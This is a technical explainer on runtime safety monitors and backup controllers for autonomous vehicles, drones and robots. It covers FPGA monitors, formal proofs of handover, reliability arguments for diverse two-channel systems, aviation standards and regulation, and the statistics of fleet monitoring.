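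In *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems*, Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues (2020) built a monitor for one emergency-braking rule using 1.81% of a small FPGA's logic. They estimate that the chip could hold three redundant monitors for each of a car's ten safety-critical computers, and they suggest this redundancy to protect against single points of failure. But all 30 monitors would depend on one chip and its power supply.

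### R2U2 in a robot's knee

R2U2, the Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit, evaluates temporal logic rules in software or on an FPGA. In *R2U2 Playground*, Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025) list uses on NASA drones, a sounding rocket, a small satellite and software for the planned Lunar Gateway station. They also warn that R2U2's usefulness depends heavily on correct configuration.

The best-documented example is Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, which Kempa, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*. Position sensors in its joints sometimes started up with an error of about 120 degrees. The control system could not distinguish this from a dangerously high force, so it froze the robot until ground staff found the cause. No new hardware was going to be launched, so the monitor had to fit into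 the spare space on the FPGA that already controlled the knee.

The existing version of R2U2 was too large, so Kempa and colleagues redesigned how it stores intermediate results. To evaluate "A has held for three steps, and B holds", the monitor may have to store B's result for three steps until A's is ready. The new version calculates the longest such wait in advance and reserves exactly enough memory, in this case four places. Installing the monitor raised the FPGA's logic use from 51.2% to 79.81% and its memory use from 2 to 27 of 32 blocks. Much of that memory lets operators load new rules without rebuilding the circuit, which matters for a robot in orbit.

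R2U2 delivers verdicts at the speed of the system clock, but a time window in a rule, such as the drone rule's three-second deadline, can add a much longer delay. If a condition must hold for the next two time steps, confirming it takes two steps. Nested windows add up, so a rule with a three-step window inside a five-step window can take eight steps to confirm.

The first rules relied on a vote. If two position sensors disagreed, the rules treated the one that differed from the motor's encoder as faulty. Then a robot on the ground developed the fault, and the recording showed the encoder jumping to an impossible 998 radians. The revised rules look for the position sensor that moved when the encoder jumped. Kempa and colleagues played recorded faults through real Robonaut2 hardware, and the monitor identified them without false alarms, but they do not report how many recordings they used.

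This monitor is well isolated in timing because it does not slow the joint controller, but it shares the controller's chip and sensors, so a hardware fault could affect both. Sharing hardware is acceptable for diagnosing a frozen joint, but a monitor that had to stop a runaway arm would need more separation.

### A timing budget

The switching rule for cars used a total delay of 0.3 seconds, which includes the wait for the next sensor reading and the time from that reading until the brakes act. The following invented budget divides this delay for a sensor that takes a reading every 100 milliseconds.

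| Stage | Time allowed | Time since the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of sensor data | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Finding obstacles in the data | 40 ms | 50 ms |
| Monitor's check | 5 ms | 55 ms |
| Switch and message to the brakes | 15 ms | 70 ms |
| Build-up of brake pressure | 130 ms | 200 ms |

In the worst case, a danger arises just after one reading, so the car waits 100 ms for the next and another 200 ms for the brakes. If finding the obstacles takes 90 ms instead of 40, every later stage starts 50 ms late and the total rises from 300 ms to 350 ms. By the earlier stopping formula, a car travelling at 20 m/s that would have stopped just short of the obstacle now hits it at about 4 m/s.

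The processor therefore has to treat a late result as a failed check. A timer starts with each reading, and if the list of obstacles has not arrived after 50 ms, the processor activates the backup. The backup must work without the missing list, for example by following an escape manoeuvre that passed the previous check. The car brakes needlessly whenever the delay was harmless, but a faster sensor makes this less frequent. With a reading every 50 ms, the car could miss one result, wait for the next and still brake within 300 ms.

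The stages took very different amounts of time in the pendulum experiment. The monitor's steps, including reading the sensors and computing the safety margin, took less than 13 microseconds in total, even when each was at its slowest. The neural network's command took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, and the control period was 4 ms. The slowest command left only 24 microseconds to spare, so a little software instrumentation could have made it late. At one per period, the 10,000 measurements also cover only about 40 seconds of operation, and a longer run might include slower commands. The design can tolerate late commands because the monitor checks every 2 ms whether the latest command is fresh and switches to the backup if it is not.

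Incoming messages also use up the monitor's time. Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino, in *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, require that

*N* × *C*<sub>message</sub> + *C*<sub>check</sub> ≤ *T*,

where *N* is the largest number of messages per round, *C*<sub>message</sub> the longest time to handle one, *C*<sub>check</sub> the longest time to evaluate all the rules, and *T* the length of a round. In their tests, 100 simple rules took 6 ms on a processor built inside an FPGA. If a round lasts 10 ms and each message takes 0.1 ms, the monitor can accept 40 messages. A faulty component that sends 60 would delay the verdict to 12 ms.

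Casimiro and colleagues therefore add a hardware observer that counts the messages in each round and times the round. The same 100 rules took only 0.3 ms on the faster processor of a Raspberry Pi, an inexpensive small computer, but that processor lacked the tracing interface that the observer needs.

### Dividing integrity levels

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assigns safety requirements an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Requirements that need no level fall under ordinary quality management (QM).

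Developing a large learned planner to level D is extremely difficult, but the standard allows developers to divide a level D requirement between redundant parts. The permitted combinations are C with A, B with B, and D with QM. If the requirement is that a car must not hit a stationary vehicle, a manufacturer could develop the planner under QM and the supervisor to level D. The supervisor here includes the monitor, the backup, the switch, and the sensors and power they depend on.

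Each part must be able to meet the requirement by itself, and the parts must be sufficiently independent. Developers have to show that no single cause can make both parts fail and that a failure of one cannot spread to the other, as it would if the planner overwrote the supervisor's memory or flooded it with messages. Some requirements stay at level D for the whole system, including integration testing and the target for random hardware failures. That target is fewer than 10 failures per billion hours, and two level B computers sharing an unreliable power supply would miss it even if they were carefully programmed.

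The division also applies only to the requirement that the developers divided. A supervisor can cause dangerous sudden braking on an empty highway even when the planner is working perfectly. The planner cannot prevent this, so the supervisor alone has to meet the requirement to avoid it.

### Bad data and attacks

A correct monitor still gives wrong verdicts if its data is old. When a car is travelling at 20 m/s, a distance to an obstacle measured half a second ago may be 10 metres too large. Each message should therefore include the time of measurement, so that the monitor can subtract the distance the car may have covered since then. If the data is older than a fixed limit, the backup should take over. A frozen sensor may keep sending an old value with a new time, so the monitor also has to check that the values change plausibly as the car moves.

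Sequence numbers reveal lost messages. Casimiro and colleagues tolerate a set number of failures in a row before they declare an input unusable, and require several successes before they trust it again. This prevents rapid switching, but waiting through two lost readings at 100 ms intervals adds 200 ms to the time budget.

A checksum, a short code computed from the message, detects accidental damage in transit, but not a sensor that measures wrongly or is deceived by an attacker. To detect those problems, the monitor has to compare different kinds of sensor, as described earlier. If two sensors report different distances to an obstacle, the safe response is to use the shorter distance.

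Attackers are most likely to enter through the part of the system with a network connection, so the monitor should not have one. Nesti and colleagues imitated an attack on their rover by doubling the speed commands from the network's partition. The monitor, which had no internet access, limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished its course. They acknowledge that this was not a proper cyberattack. They did not test whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor.

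The ability to load new rules was useful on Robonaut2, but it also gives an attacker a way to switch off protection. A monitor should accept only rules with a valid digital signature, load them only while the vehicle is parked, and keep the old rules if any check fails. An attacker can also cause harm by repeatedly triggering the backup, which is another reason to choose a backup that pulls a car over to the roadside instead of stopping it in its lane.

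If the monitor itself breaks its timing limits, a ground vehicle can usually stop safely. Casimiro and colleagues warn that other systems may have no good response prepared. They cite the overload alarms during the Apollo 11 Moon landing, which the crew rightly disregarded.

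## Showing that the processor itself can be trusted

A company that wants to fly its delivery drone beside the airport has to convince the aviation authority that the on-line processor works. It has to show that:

- the rules describe what safety really requires;
- the code evaluates those rules correctly;
- the backup function can save the drone from every state in which it might take over;
- the sensors, monitor, switch and motors together react in time.

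The company needs evidence for all four. A perfect braking manoeuvre is no help if the code confuses metres with feet.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

A proof covers every case in a mathematical model, including those no tester would think to try. It works best for the code and the backup. Engineers can prove that a program matches its formulas, or let a tool such as Copilot generate the program from them, and they can prove that a braking manoeuvre ends in time. But they cannot prove that the formulas are right, or that the real drone brakes at 3 m/s².

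Simulation can expose a wrong rule because people can see what the drone does when it follows the rule, but only in the situations they simulate.

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults, such as freezing a sensor, delaying a message, corrupting the memory or making the planner steer the aircraft straight at the boundary. This tests parts of the processor that ordinary flights rarely use. If the processor handles 300 randomly chosen faults correctly, the engineers can be 95% confident that it mishandles fewer than 1% of faults of that kind, but the result doesn't apply to kinds of fault they did not inject.

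Field trials include the real wind, wiring and motors, so they can check the numbers that proofs and simulations assume. Engineers can fly the drone toward the boundary and measure how long it takes to start braking. But trials are expensive, and there are usually too few of them to show that the failure rate is low.

### Proving the handover

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024), from NASA's Langley Research Center, presents a general proof for unmanned aircraft with a monitor and a backup. It uses PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof, with an extension for systems that combine continuous motion and on-off decisions. The primary function can be a black box, such as a neural network, as long as its speed has known limits.

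The monitor checks a condition *M* at least once every τ seconds and hands over when *M* is false. The designers also choose a condition *G* that describes the states from which the backup can take over. To prove that the aircraft always meets a safety requirement *S*, they have to prove three smaller statements:

1. At the start, *S* is true, and so is *M* or *G*.
2. If the aircraft is safe and the primary function flies it under monitoring, *S* remains true, and *G* is true whenever *M* is false.
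3. From any state in which *G* is true, the backup keeps *S* true for as long as it flies.

If the backup can also return control, a fourth statement ensures that *M* is true when it does.

In the first of three examples, one drone follows another and must stay more than *D* metres behind it. Both fly at speeds between *V*<sub>min</sub> and *V*<sub>max</sub>, and the follower can brake at *A*. In the worst case, it closes in at *V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub> until the next check and only then starts to brake. The monitor therefore has to require a gap of more than

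*D* + (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)τ + (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)² / 2*A*.

With *D* = 10 m, a speed difference of 10 m/s, braking of 2 m/s² and a check every half second, the threshold is 40 m. The formula printed in the article gives only 34.75 m because it treats the follower as also braking during the half second before the check. With that threshold, the drones could end up 4.75 m apart. The difference is probably a misprint, since PVS checks the formula in the proof files, not the one in the article. But a programmer who copied the printed version would build an unsafe monitor, so someone also has to check that the code uses the formula from the proof.

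The proofs also showed that the designers had to add limits. In the first example, τ must not exceed (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)/*A*, which is 5 seconds with the numbers above.

In the second example, a drone meets another one flying straight towards it and moves aside. Moving *D* metres sideways takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds, and the two drones approach each other at up to 2*V*<sub>max</sub>, so the monitor has to act while the gap is still more than

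*D* + 2*V*<sub>max</sub>(τ + √(2*D*/*A*)).

For a separation of 25 m, a top speed of 15 m/s, a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² and checks every half second, that distance is 190 m. The proof assumes that the other drone stays on its line, so it does not apply if both drones dodge to the same side. Slagel and colleagues also proved that the drone returns to normal flight afterwards in at least one possible run, whereas the safety proof covers every run.

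The third example is a fixed-wing aircraft that must stay inside a circular airspace. When it leaves an inner circle, the backup turns it counter-clockwise until it faces the centre, then flies it straight there. If the inner circle is too small, the aircraft may fly round the centre without ever facing it. With speed limits of 15 m/s in each of the two horizontal directions and a turn rate of 0.2 radians per second, the inner circle needs a radius of more than 300 m. The ring around it must be about 223 m wide to fit the distance flown between checks plus two turning radii.

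These models omit wind and sensor errors, and the third also omits altitude. A strong wind would widen the turn, so the company would have to add wind to the model or restrict flights to calmer weather.

### Putting old bugs back into an autopilot

A monitor that learns what normal behaviour looks like has no formula to prove correct, so engineers have to measure how well it works. Rife, Huang and Guyer (2019), in *Applying Sensor Integrity Concepts to Detect Intermittent Bugs in Aviation Software*, designed such a monitor to find software bugs during flight. It reads variables inside the autopilot program and hands over to a small, thoroughly verified landing program if their values look abnormal. They defined four performance metrics:

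- The *time-to-alert* is the longest permitted time between a bug becoming dangerous and the backup taking over. In aviation it can be as short as two seconds.
- The *loss-of-integrity probability* is the permitted chance that a bug causes a major failure without a timely alert.
- The *minimum detectable bias* is the smallest disturbance of the variables that the monitor can detect reliably. The autopilot has to tolerate anything smaller.
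- The *alarm probability* is the permitted chance of any alarm, true or false, since either one interrupts the flight.

Like the drone's processor, this monitor is meant to reduce the testing needed before release. In Rife and colleagues' example, a dangerous bug has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the tests and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being missed by the monitor, so the chance of a failure is 1 in a billion. They do not say whether these chances are per hour, per flight or for some other period.

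Rife and colleagues also calculated that, if the monitor's readings followed a normal distribution and the alarm probability were 1 in 2,000, the monitor would reliably detect only disturbances of about eight standard deviations or more. They consider this a modest limitation, but say that nobody has yet shown that aviation software can tolerate disturbances up to that size.

To test a prototype monitor, the researchers put three old bugs back into ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. The first commanded too much pitch when the aircraft stalled in a turn, the second made the aircraft fly away when it should have circled, and the third kept it from levelling off after a climb. Reusing these bugs is more realistic than inventing errors, because ArduPilot's own tests had missed all three. The researchers simulated about 20 flights for each bug and set the monitor to a false-alarm rate of 20%.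 It raised an alarm in 65% of the moments when the first bug was active, 55% for the second and 99% for the third.

An alarm that went off at random 20% of the time would have detected 20% of those moments, so the monitor did find real signs of the bugs. But a 20% false alarm rate means about 600 false alarms in 3,000 healthy moments, and each flight had at least 3,000 moments. The researchers had also trained the monitor on flights with the same bug, in which a person had labelled the faulty moments, so the test doesn't show that the monitor can find unknown bugs, which is its purpose. The researchers plan to train later versions on normal flights only.

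### 360 false alarms for each hazard

Even a tiny false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a monitor checks many times a second. At ten checks a second, the drone's monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, there is a false alarm about every 28 hours. If a real hazard arises once in 10,000 hours, there are about 360 false alarms for each real hazard.

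One way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several detections in a row, but this helps less than it might because successive checks use nearly the same data. Glare on a camera or a reflected satellite signal can last for seconds, so a check a tenth of a second later will often repeat the mistake. Two false detections in a row therefore occur far more often than the once in a million million checks expected if the checks were independent.

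The next table shows how much this matters. Its last column assumes that each false detection has a 50% chance of continuing at the next check.

| Detections required in a row | Added delay | False alarms in 10,000 h, independent checks | False alarms in 10,000 h, half continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 360 | 360 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 0.00036 | 180 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | practically none | 90 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | practically none | 0.7 |

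When errors persist, the monitor must wait for ten detections in a row for false alarms to be rarer than real hazards. This adds 0.9 seconds, during which the drone flies another 13.5 m at 15 m/s. The designers have to add this distance to the takeover threshold, so the monitor will also intervene on some flights where the drone would have turned away in time.

Requiring repeated detections can also make the monitor miss hazards. With one of the ArduPilot bugs, it detected a hazard in 55% of checks. If those checks were independent, the chance of ten detections in a row would be 0.25%. A rule that requires detections in six of the last ten checks allows for gaps but lets more false alarms through.

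Engineers should therefore measure how long false detections last and count separate episodes per hour of flight, because the number of checks overstates the evidence. The drone completes three million checks in only 83 hours. If all those hours fall in one sunny week, the absence of false alarms provides little evidence about fog or snow.

### Why two measured failure rates cannot be multiplied

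Suppose tests show that the drone's planner and the monitor each fail on 1 in 1,000 dangerous approaches. Both can fail together more often than the one in a million that multiplying these rates gives, because some approaches are harder than others. For example, if 1% of approaches take place in fog, and each part independently fails on 10% of those and on no others, each still fails once in 1,000 approaches overall. But both fail together once in 10,000 approaches, a hundred times the multiplied rate.

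Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for the probability that both parts fail:

*p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

The second term, a covariance, measures how much the same situations tend to be difficult for both parts. In the fog example it accounts for 99% of the joint failures, and testing the two parts separately doesn't reveal it. Having different teams write the two programs doesn't remove it, because experiments have repeatedly found that such programs do not fail independently. Two different programs can still be much safer than one. Airbus has used them in its flight controls for a very large number of flight hours, apparently without a critical failure. But nobody can calculate the benefit for a particular system from the two failure rates alone.

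The same problem affects the one-in-a-billion figure for the ArduPilot monitor. That figure depends on the monitor's miss rate of 1 in 100,000 holding for bugs that survived testing, and these may be the bugs whose effects look most normal.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to be shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

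Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby define B as perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Their argument has three steps:

1. If A works on this demand, or if B is perfect, the reactor shuts down. A dangerous failure therefore requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
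3. B is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arises. A's failure on this particular demand therefore gives no information about B, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

If A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. The 1% is not a measured failure rate. A monitor that fails on 1% of demands is certainly imperfect, so its probability of imperfection is 100% and the bound rises to 1 in 1,000.

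#### Where the 1% comes from

The probability that B is imperfect is a judgement based on reviews, proofs and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1% and 0.01% credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim that B is perfect, and the engineers then have to replace B entirely.

An assessor's uncertainty about the two numbers can also make the bound too low. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to be good or poor. If they are good, A fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and B has a 0.1% chance of being imperfect. If they are poor, the figures are 19 in 10,000 and 1.9%. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1%, which give a simple bound of 1 in 100,000, but the average of the two products is 1.8 in 100,000.

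Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability *C* that A and B share a fault, such as a misunderstood requirement, that makes both fail every time. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>,

where *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the assessor's averages when there is no shared fault. With *C* at 1 in 100,000, a limit that British nuclear assessors use for shared faults, the example gives about 1 in 50,000. Improving both A and B to 1 in 10,000 would bring the total down only to about 1 in 100,000, because *C* stays the same.

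#### Conditions and replies

The argument applies only where either channel can make the system safe. *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning*, a summary of the argument, lists a guaranteed safe state as its first condition. The two channels must share as little machinery as possible, and hardware failures need a separate calculation.

Vehicles that have to keep moving fit less well, so Littlewood and Rushby derived a second bound for a monitor that watches a continuously working primary function. The rate of undetected failures is at most

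*M*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>,

where *F*<sub>A</sub> is the failure rate of the primary function and *M*<sub>1</sub> the rate of failures due to shared parts. If the drone's planner fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the product is one failure in 10 million hours. If a shared satellite receiver misleads both of them once in a million hours, the total is 1.1 failures per million hours, and the receiver causes most of them. The bound also covers only detection. The backup still has to work after the alarm.

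The argument suits a monitor such as a geofence check, which applies a simple formula to reliable data, but not the perception monitors that compare camera images with training data, since those are known to make mistakes. Littlewood and Rushby similarly argue that how well a monitored rule matches the real danger varies from case to case, so assessors have to treat this match as a matter of reliability and cannot call it perfect.

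Later work mostly aims to use weaker assumptions about what assessors believe. *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) does not assume that the two beliefs are independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarize the method as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's chance of being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000, the doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. The remaining 15% doubt, for which the method gives no such limit on the failure rate, is large for a passenger aircraft.

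*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) replaces "perfect" with "quasi-perfect", so B may have a failure probability too small to matter in practice. *Reasoning About the Reliability of Multi-version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (Burns and Littlewood, 2010) extends the approach to real-time systems. In such systems, a monitor that gives the right answer too late has failed, so a claim of perfection must also cover its timing.

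### When the intervention does the damage

A second channel reduces missed hazards but adds another source of needless interventions. In the example with 360 false alarms per hazard, even a monitor that averts every hazard makes the drone safer only if fewer than 1 in 360 needless interventions causes an equally serious accident. Hovering for a few seconds probably meets this condition, but cutting the motors over a street would not.

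Littlewood and Rushby calculate the rate of needless interventions in a similar way. They multiply the rate for an imperfect monitor by the chance that the monitor is imperfect, then add a term for shared parts. The primary function offers no protection here, because the monitor can raise a false alarm on its own. They suggest that the chance of imperfection may have to be as low as one in a million unless a false alarm does little harm or tests have already shown that false alarms are rare.

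A monitor with a bad rule can cause serious harm. On American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, in May 1997, an onboard monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. When the aircraft did roll that fast, the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A proof of the monitor's code would not have prevented this, because the monitor followed its rule correctly.

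Trying to avoid false alarms can also disable a monitor. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, while other tanks still held plenty. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but another computer ignored its warning unless both fuel control computers had failed. One of the fuel control computers still counted as healthy, although it could no longer send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers suppressed the warning to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and would rarely cause a false alarm.

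### What ASTM F3269-21 asks for

Aviation has a published standard for this kind of architecture, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). ASTM, a private standards organization, published the first edition in 2017. The standard grew out of NASA's work on automatic ground collision avoidance. Hook and Skoog recall in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called that work "the golden ring for certifying autonomy".

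The standard covers a primary function that has not gone through accepted aviation design methods. Around it, the designer has to build a monitor, a switch, one or more backups and an input manager, which checks incoming data before the other parts use it. The main requirements are that the designer must:

- develop these parts to the level of assurance that the aircraft's specification demands;
- measure and allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery;
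- prevent dangerous jolts when control changes hands;
- detect and handle failures in the monitor, switch, backups and input manager;
- calculate the conditions that the system covers, and use it only within them.

The covered conditions are those in which at least one monitor and at least one backup work:

*D*<sub>RTA</sub> = (*D*<sub>RF1</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>RF2</sub> ∪ …) ∩ (*D*<sub>M1</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>M2</sub> ∪ …).

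Each *D*<sub>RF</sub> contains the conditions in which one backup works, and each *D*<sub>M</sub> contains those in which one monitor works. If the drone can hover safely in winds of up to 12 m/s and its monitor needs a good satellite signal, the company must not fly it in stronger winds or between tall buildings that block the signal. The company can add a backup for strong winds or a monitor that doesn't need satellites, but each addition needs its own evidence.

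ASTM recommends but does not require an acceptable false-alarm rate and protection against rapid switching. It also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor primary function. Littlewood and Rushby's bound for monitored systems shows why this advice matters. If the primary function fails once in 10 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is one undetected failure in 10,000 hours. The aircraft guidelines they cite are stricter than F3269 because they pair a monitor at level A (the highest assurance level) with a primary function at level C.

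### What remains for the regulator

The requirements in F3269-21 set no numerical limits for failures, false alarms or delay. The company has to derive these from a safety assessment, write them into the drone's specification and verify them. ASTM also leaves the integration of hardware and software to other standards. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, whose group included an FAA software specialist, explain in *ASTM F3269* that applicants agree with the authority on which larger system the processor protects, for example the whole aircraft or only its engine. They state that the monitor and backup need the same assurance level as the primary function's task, so a level A task needs a level A monitor and backup.

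The expected benefit is that companies can update the primary function after certification with little new paperwork, provided the authority accepts that the update does not affect the monitor and backup. But a faster planner, for example, may approach the boundary at speeds the original proof did not cover.

The FAA can accept an ASTM standard as a way of showing compliance, but the standard is not itself a regulation. The FAA may also require changes to it, as it did when it accepted a different ASTM standard, for small conventional aeroplanes, in *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025).

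The FAA's current approach to AI dates from a July 2024 roadmap. According to FAA slides from September 2024, the agency wants to use existing regulations as far as possible, proceed step by step and leave it to applicants to demonstrate compliance. It distinguishes learned AI, which no longer changes in service, from learning AI, which does. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, quotes the roadmap as recommending experimental aircraft and small drones to gain early experience, well before scheduled passenger flights. At the same time, according to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, safety assurance for such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance.

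US government researchers are looking for alternatives. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a 2021–2024 project, assessed run-time assurance among other methods. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops a safety argument for a learned system at the highest assurance level. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026) helps applicants prepare for discussions with the authority.

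The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules specifically for AI in aviation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2) (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). It applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025).

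A delivery drone that flies without human supervision goes beyond both levels. According to the drone blog 120magl, the proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. A company that wants to put a learned planner in such a drone, guarded by an on-line processor, would therefore still have to agree on the evidence with EASA case by case.

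## Watching systems in the field and acting on what is found

An on-line processor reacts to one vehicle within milliseconds. Over weeks and months, the company that runs the fleet checks whether the processor's assumptions still hold, and changes the vehicles or the service when they don't. For example, a delivery drone with weakening brakes may stop short of the airport boundary on every flight, but a little closer to it each month. No single flight triggers the drone's monitor, but the company can see the trend in the fleet's records.

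### What to record

An engineer should be able to reconstruct each intervention from its record and judge whether it was necessary. The record should include the drone's position and speed, the planner's proposed command, the command that reached the motors, the monitor's margin and verdict, and the raw sensor data from several seconds before and after the intervention. It should also list the software version of every part involved.

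The drone has to record uneventful flying too. Fifty interventions mean little without the number of hours flown, and engineers need those hours broken down by weather, place and software version. They also need to know how long the monitor was off or had no valid data, because a drone whose monitor has failed produces a record without any interventions. Hazards that the monitor missed leave no entry either. Engineers can find some of them by running the records of ordinary flights through a slower, more thorough check on the ground.

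### Tying each number to a claim

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Engineers attach a safety performance indicator, which is a measured quantity with a threshold, to one claim in that argument. If the quantity crosses the threshold, they treat the claim as false.

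The following indicators, with invented thresholds, would suit the drone.

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The drone can brake at 3 m/s² | Braking measured in each takeover | Any value below 3 m/s² |
| The backup takes effect within 0.3 s | Delay measured in each takeover | Any delay above 0.3 s |
| The planner heads into the airport at most once in 10,000 hours | Justified takeovers at the boundary per flight hour | Clearly more than one in 10,000 hours |
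| The drone stays outside the airport | Boundary crossings | One |

Boundary crossings are a lagging indicator because they count failures that have already happened. The other indicators are leading ones, which can give warning beforehand. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with later accidents and correcting them.

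A claim can be false while its indicator looks normal. For example, the drone may brake well in every takeover all summer but not in freezing rain. A safety case also contains too many claims for engineers to give each one an indicator. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose further indicators that test the first set. One warns when an accident happens although no leading indicator had crossed its threshold. Another warns when new violations arrive before engineers have finished analysing the old ones, and a third when the same violation continues after a repair. They have not yet tried these further indicators on a fleet.

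Responses to a fault range from a lower speed limit or a smaller service area to grounding every vehicle. How fast the operator must act depends on how many hours the fleet flies. Suppose a fault causes one serious accident in 100,000 flight hours. A small fleet that flies 50 hours a day would have one about every five and a half years, so the operator may have time for a careful repair. A fleet that flies 5,000 hours a day would have one every 20 days. If the repair takes six weeks, the operator should expect about two accidents in the meantime, and has to restrict flights as soon as it finds the fault. Grounding is the right response if the backup itself has failed, or if the cause is unknown and nobody can tell which restriction would help.

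### Has the rate really risen?

A single boundary crossing disproves the claim that the drone never crosses. Rates are harder to judge because they also vary by chance.

Operators can track the rate of harsh interventions, in which the processor brakes a car suddenly. Sudden braking is risky even when nothing is in front of the car, because a vehicle behind may run into it. Cruise, a robotaxi company, recalled its software over this risk (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*). In an invented example, a fleet had 20 harsh interventions in 20,000 hours before a software update and 9 in 5,000 hours after it. The rate rose from 1.0 to 1.8 per thousand hours, an increase of 80%.

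If the update changed nothing, each of the 29 interventions had a 20% chance of falling in the later period, because that period contains 5,000 of the 25,000 hours. The probability that nine or more fell there is

Σ<sub>*k*=9…29</sub> C(29, *k*) 0.2<sup>*k*</sup> 0.8<sup>29−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.11,

where C(29, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* interventions out of 29. Chance alone would produce an increase this large about one time in nine. At 95% confidence, the new rate could be anything from 28% lower than the old one to about four times as high.

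The next table shows how the evidence would build up if the new rate stayed at 1.8 and the fleet drove 1,000 hours a day.

| Days after the update | Harsh interventions | Probability of so many if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 11% |
| 10 | 18 | 5% |
| 20 | 36 | 2% |

An 11% probability does not show that the update is harmless, and waiting 20 days exposes the public to any fault it has. A sensible operator would stop installing the update on more cars after five days and look at the nine recordings. If several show the car braking for the same shadow, the engineers do not need more statistics to know there is a fault.

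Serious events can be assessed with far less data. If the safety case allows one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million hours and the first happens within 20,000 hours, the probability of a collision that early at the allowed rate is 0.2%.

A real increase can also come from something other than the update. Suppose both software versions brake harshly 2 times per thousand hours downtown and 0.5 times per thousand hours in the suburbs. If the share of driving done downtown rose from a third to 87% in the week of the update, the overall rate would rise from 1.0 to 1.8 per thousand hours even though the software brakes no differently. The best protection is to run the old and new versions at the same time on the same routes. Watching many indicators also produces false alarms. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by chance, at least one will do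 so after 64% of updates.

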